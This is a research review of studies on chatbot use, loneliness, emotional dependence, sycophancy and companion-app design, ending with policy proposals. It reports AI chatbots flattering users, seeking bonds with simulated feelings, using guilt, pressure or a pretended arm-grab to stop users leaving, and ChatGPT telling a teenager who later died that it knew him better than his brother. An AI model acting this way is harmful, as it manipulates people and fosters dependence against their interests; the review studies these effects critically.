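Preferences moved toward AI in the personal and open-ended groups and hardly changed in the non-personal group. Only people assigned personal topics had a significantly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group. They still chose a human far more often than AI, and at least 15% of them chose both, so some had added AI to their options without ruling out people.

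ChatGPT was just as available to people who discussed history and technology, so availability alone didn't change whom they wanted to confide in. This fits the idea that people need a good personal conversation with an AI before their expectations change. A simpler explanation is that after 28 personal conversations with ChatGPT, people may tick "chatbot" for personal issues because doing so is now familiar.

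The trial had no group that went without AI. The non-personal group partly makes up for this, because a holiday or a news story about chatbots should have affected all three groups. A bigger problem is that the analysis included only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The most common reason for exclusion was missing too many daily tasks. Some of those people were probably busy, but others may have stopped because they didn't like talking to ChatGPT. Excluding them would make people seem more drawn to it than they were.

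The groups also differed before the conversations began, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If each group had about 327 people, random assignment alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1% of trials. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have dropped out mainly from the group that had to do so. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and the shift remained, but the adjustment can't fully correct for different kinds of people dropping out of each group.

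Participants used ChatGPT because the researchers told them to, so their changed preferences don't show that people would choose to use it more and more. The usage records are some evidence against that. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the same trial and found that participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with little change over the four weeks. Those who typed instead of talking averaged 4.4 minutes, less than the researchers had asked for.

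### Loneliness and dependence in the same trial

By the end of the month, participants were less lonely on average and socialized less, but both changes were tiny. Fang and colleagues warn that the season or other outside events could have caused them.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. But people chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused these changes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, would probably become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for starting scores wouldn't correct for that.

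Preference for AI rose most among people assigned personal topics, yet at typical levels of use they were less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who chose their own topics. The questions about dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. A person can come to see AI as a reasonable choice for personal problems without feeling either. However, the people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own.

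### A year on Character.AI

A month may be too short for friendships to weaken. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented personas, such as fictional characters and romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. They also tended to use the chatbots more for companionship and to tell the chatbots more about themselves. Path dependence could explain this, but so could a stable difference between people who like chatbots and people who don't. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots. Intensive early use predicted who would continue, but using the chatbots mainly for companionship did not.

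Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Their estimate has two parts. For each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use, people spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. For each standard deviation of additional time with others, well-being was about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

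−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

An average difference of 0.02 standard deviations is very small. If nothing else differed, a random person from the lower-use group would have higher well-being than one from the higher-use group only about 51% of the time.

The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also asked about current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who moved to a new city might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all because of the move. Chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later.

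Only 37% of the original participants returned. Nearly all the losses were people no longer active on the recruitment site, who made up about 60% of the original sample. But people who had used the chatbots intensively were less likely to return, so the survey lost many of the users whose answers mattered most. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but it can only adjust for differences they measured or modeled.

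### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the comparison that both of those studies lack. The researchers recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other.

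The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the control group's. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also reported more social support and more in-person contact. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

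This is better evidence of displacement than the Character.AI survey, because Zhao and colleagues decided who gave up AI. But it is mostly about a different kind of use. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3% of their conversation topics. A man who can't ask ChatGPT why his tap is leaking may ask his neighbor, and they may end up talking for half an hour. In written comments, about 8% of the two-week group described asking people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

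This fits the first part of the patience argument, since asking a chatbot is less trouble than asking a neighbor. It doesn't require anyone to confide in the chatbot or feel attached to it. It also helps explain how practical use could reduce human contact even though non-personal conversations didn't change preferences in the OpenAI trial. People may still want to confide in a friend but run into friends less often.

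Participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected their social lives to improve. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. But only 66% of the control group answered that follow-up, compared with 76% of the two-week group, so the later figure is less reliable.

### When there is nobody to call

Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work by De Freitas and others in which AI companions reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. That work included daily 15-minute conversations over a week.

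Longer trials have found neither much benefit nor much harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that a patient chatbot is addictive for almost anyone who tries it, though paid volunteers may differ from people who download a companion app themselves.

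Within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern. But their measure recorded only the size of the effect, not whether it was helpful or harmful, so a larger effect could have been helpful.

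The patience argument applies only to users who have someone to turn away from. A widower who cares for a disabled son and rarely leaves the house may have no friends to call. A chatbot can't displace friendships he doesn't have, and feeling heard for half an hour may benefit him. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), people described turning to AI when they were isolated or found their existing support insufficient.

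Some of them also came to look forward to AI instead of human contact. Loneliness can push people to join a club or call a cousin, and a chatbot that eases it might weaken that push. In Shi and colleagues' five-minute experiments, people learned that a human listener can be less judgmental than expected. Someone who always chooses AI for fear of being judged may never learn this.

Studies in which most participants have friends and family can't settle either possibility. A better trial would recruit isolated people, give some a chatbot and others a weekly call from a volunteer, and track their contact with other people for at least a year.

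### What flattery adds

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came close to the ideal test of flattery. For three weeks, people discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Another group had no AI conversations. All three versions were equally patient, and none remembered earlier conversations.

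People who used the sycophantic version ended up almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. On a 7-point scale, that gap was 0.37 points smaller than among people who used the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), but they did not spend less time with other people over the three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when people feel easily understood by AI, they expect more understanding from each other. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected that it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, but the second could plausibly keep someone from calling a friend or relative about the problem.

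In each dilemma, the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so agreement and neutrality probably differed more than they would in ordinary use. The experiment also can't show how much a patient but neutral AI shifts preferences, because the weekly question about seeking advice referred to each person's assigned chatbot, and the group without AI had none.

Another group talked briefly with all three versions, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They chose it mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies made people more likely to say they would return. These people were also less willing to repair a conflict they had discussed, possibly because the sycophantic replies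 mentioned the other person less often.

### Chatbots that seek a bond

Besides flattering a user's opinions, a chatbot can act as though it wants a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this behaviour in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They used a steering vector, which is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. They made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, simulated feelings and claims of personal experience at the warm end. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

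On a 100-point scale, people at first found the warm, bond-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people got used to the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Yet those who had the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more interested in AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put some people off. None of the versions improved people's emotional or social health.

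Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting more while liking less, a pattern also found in some addictions. They classified 23% of participants this way, but that figure is hard to interpret because they sorted people by whether two noisy scores rose or fell, so some would fit the pattern by chance. Comparing the versions is more useful. For every 23 people who got a bond-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

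The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the design. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some people to emotional topics and others to politics. Emotional topics raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, while bond-seeking design raised it by 2.7. As in the OpenAI trial, everyone had equal access to the AI, and people came to rely on it more when they used it for personal matters. If patience draws people in, it probably does so by making personal conversations easy to start.

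Trials like these report averages, and a few thousand adults are too few to estimate how often conversations with a chatbot take a rare, tragic course. In their policy paper, Shi and colleagues cite Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In some messages, ChatGPT had told him that it knew him better than his brother did.

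### Apps that won't let people leave

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies tried to prolong the conversation through guilt, curiosity or pressure, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did this.

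They then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and were free to leave.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
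| A pretense of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell did. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time, but curiosity did when the reply was a hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages. In three-quarters of the conversations that continued, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many people were polite even though the program's replies were rude.

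This shows that retention design can delay an exit by a minute or so, but not that it brings people back the next day. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app. Guilt had no measurable role when people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, but the tactics may work differently on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

### Measures against overuse

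Ending manipulative goodbyes is the measure with the most direct experimental support, because that experiment included the ordinary farewell that would replace them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) similarly recommends that teenagers' AI companions let conversations end naturally and not express jealousy or distress when a user leaves. Flourish shows that an app can do without these tactics. The proven benefit is small, though, and nobody has shown that polite goodbyes lead people to spend more time with friends.

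Making models less sycophantic also has experimental support, from the three-week comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues. Letting users choose the style would probably not be enough, since most of those who tried all three styles chose the flattering one. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like the colder versions more over the month, which may ease any fear companies have that a more reserved chatbot will lose users.

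There is much less evidence for break reminders. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an earlier design in which a message appears after 20 minutes with the option to exit or continue. People in the OpenAI trial averaged about five minutes a day, so most would rarely have seen it. Heavy users would see it more often, but *Safety Nudges* (2026) notes from research on other software that interruptions can add stress and that people learn to ignore repeated warnings. Those findings are a reason to test break reminders before relying on them.

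Shi and colleagues suggest that AI systems should encourage users to take the same problem to a friend, relative or professional. ChatGPT may already have been doing this to some extent in their trial. Fang and colleagues' automated classifiers found reminders of the value of human connection in 23% of its text messages, averaged across users, and suggestions of social activities in 15%. These rates look high for conversations that were often about other things, so the classifiers may have overcounted. Users' preferences still shifted toward AI. The trial had no version of ChatGPT that never mentioned other people, so it can't show whether the reminders did nothing or prevented a larger shift.

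California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to protect vulnerable users and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person could be misled. Disclosure may prevent deception, but it probably won't stop preferences from shifting, since everyone in the OpenAI trial knew they were using ChatGPT. In their policy paper, Shi and colleagues argue that such laws should clearly cover general-purpose chatbots and address changes that build up over months. They propose telling new users that AI may change whom they turn to for support, and notifying them when a practical conversation becomes emotional. Notices can work in some settings, as a short warning roughly halved attitude change in Orchinik and Rand's political experiment. But that warning was about hidden motives, and its effect may not carry over to a chatbot that someone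 finds comforting.

They also want regulators to limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations. The evidence for this is weak so far. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot with memory. The memory made little difference to most outcomes, although people saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that kept no memory between sessions.

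The proposed independent audits would check whether heavy emotional use goes along with loneliness and less human contact. Like the heavy-use results in the OpenAI trial, they couldn't show whether the use causes the loneliness, because lonely people may use chatbots more. Companies could get a clearer answer by switching on a break reminder or a prompt to call a friend for a random half of consenting users, then asking both halves several months later how often they see other people.
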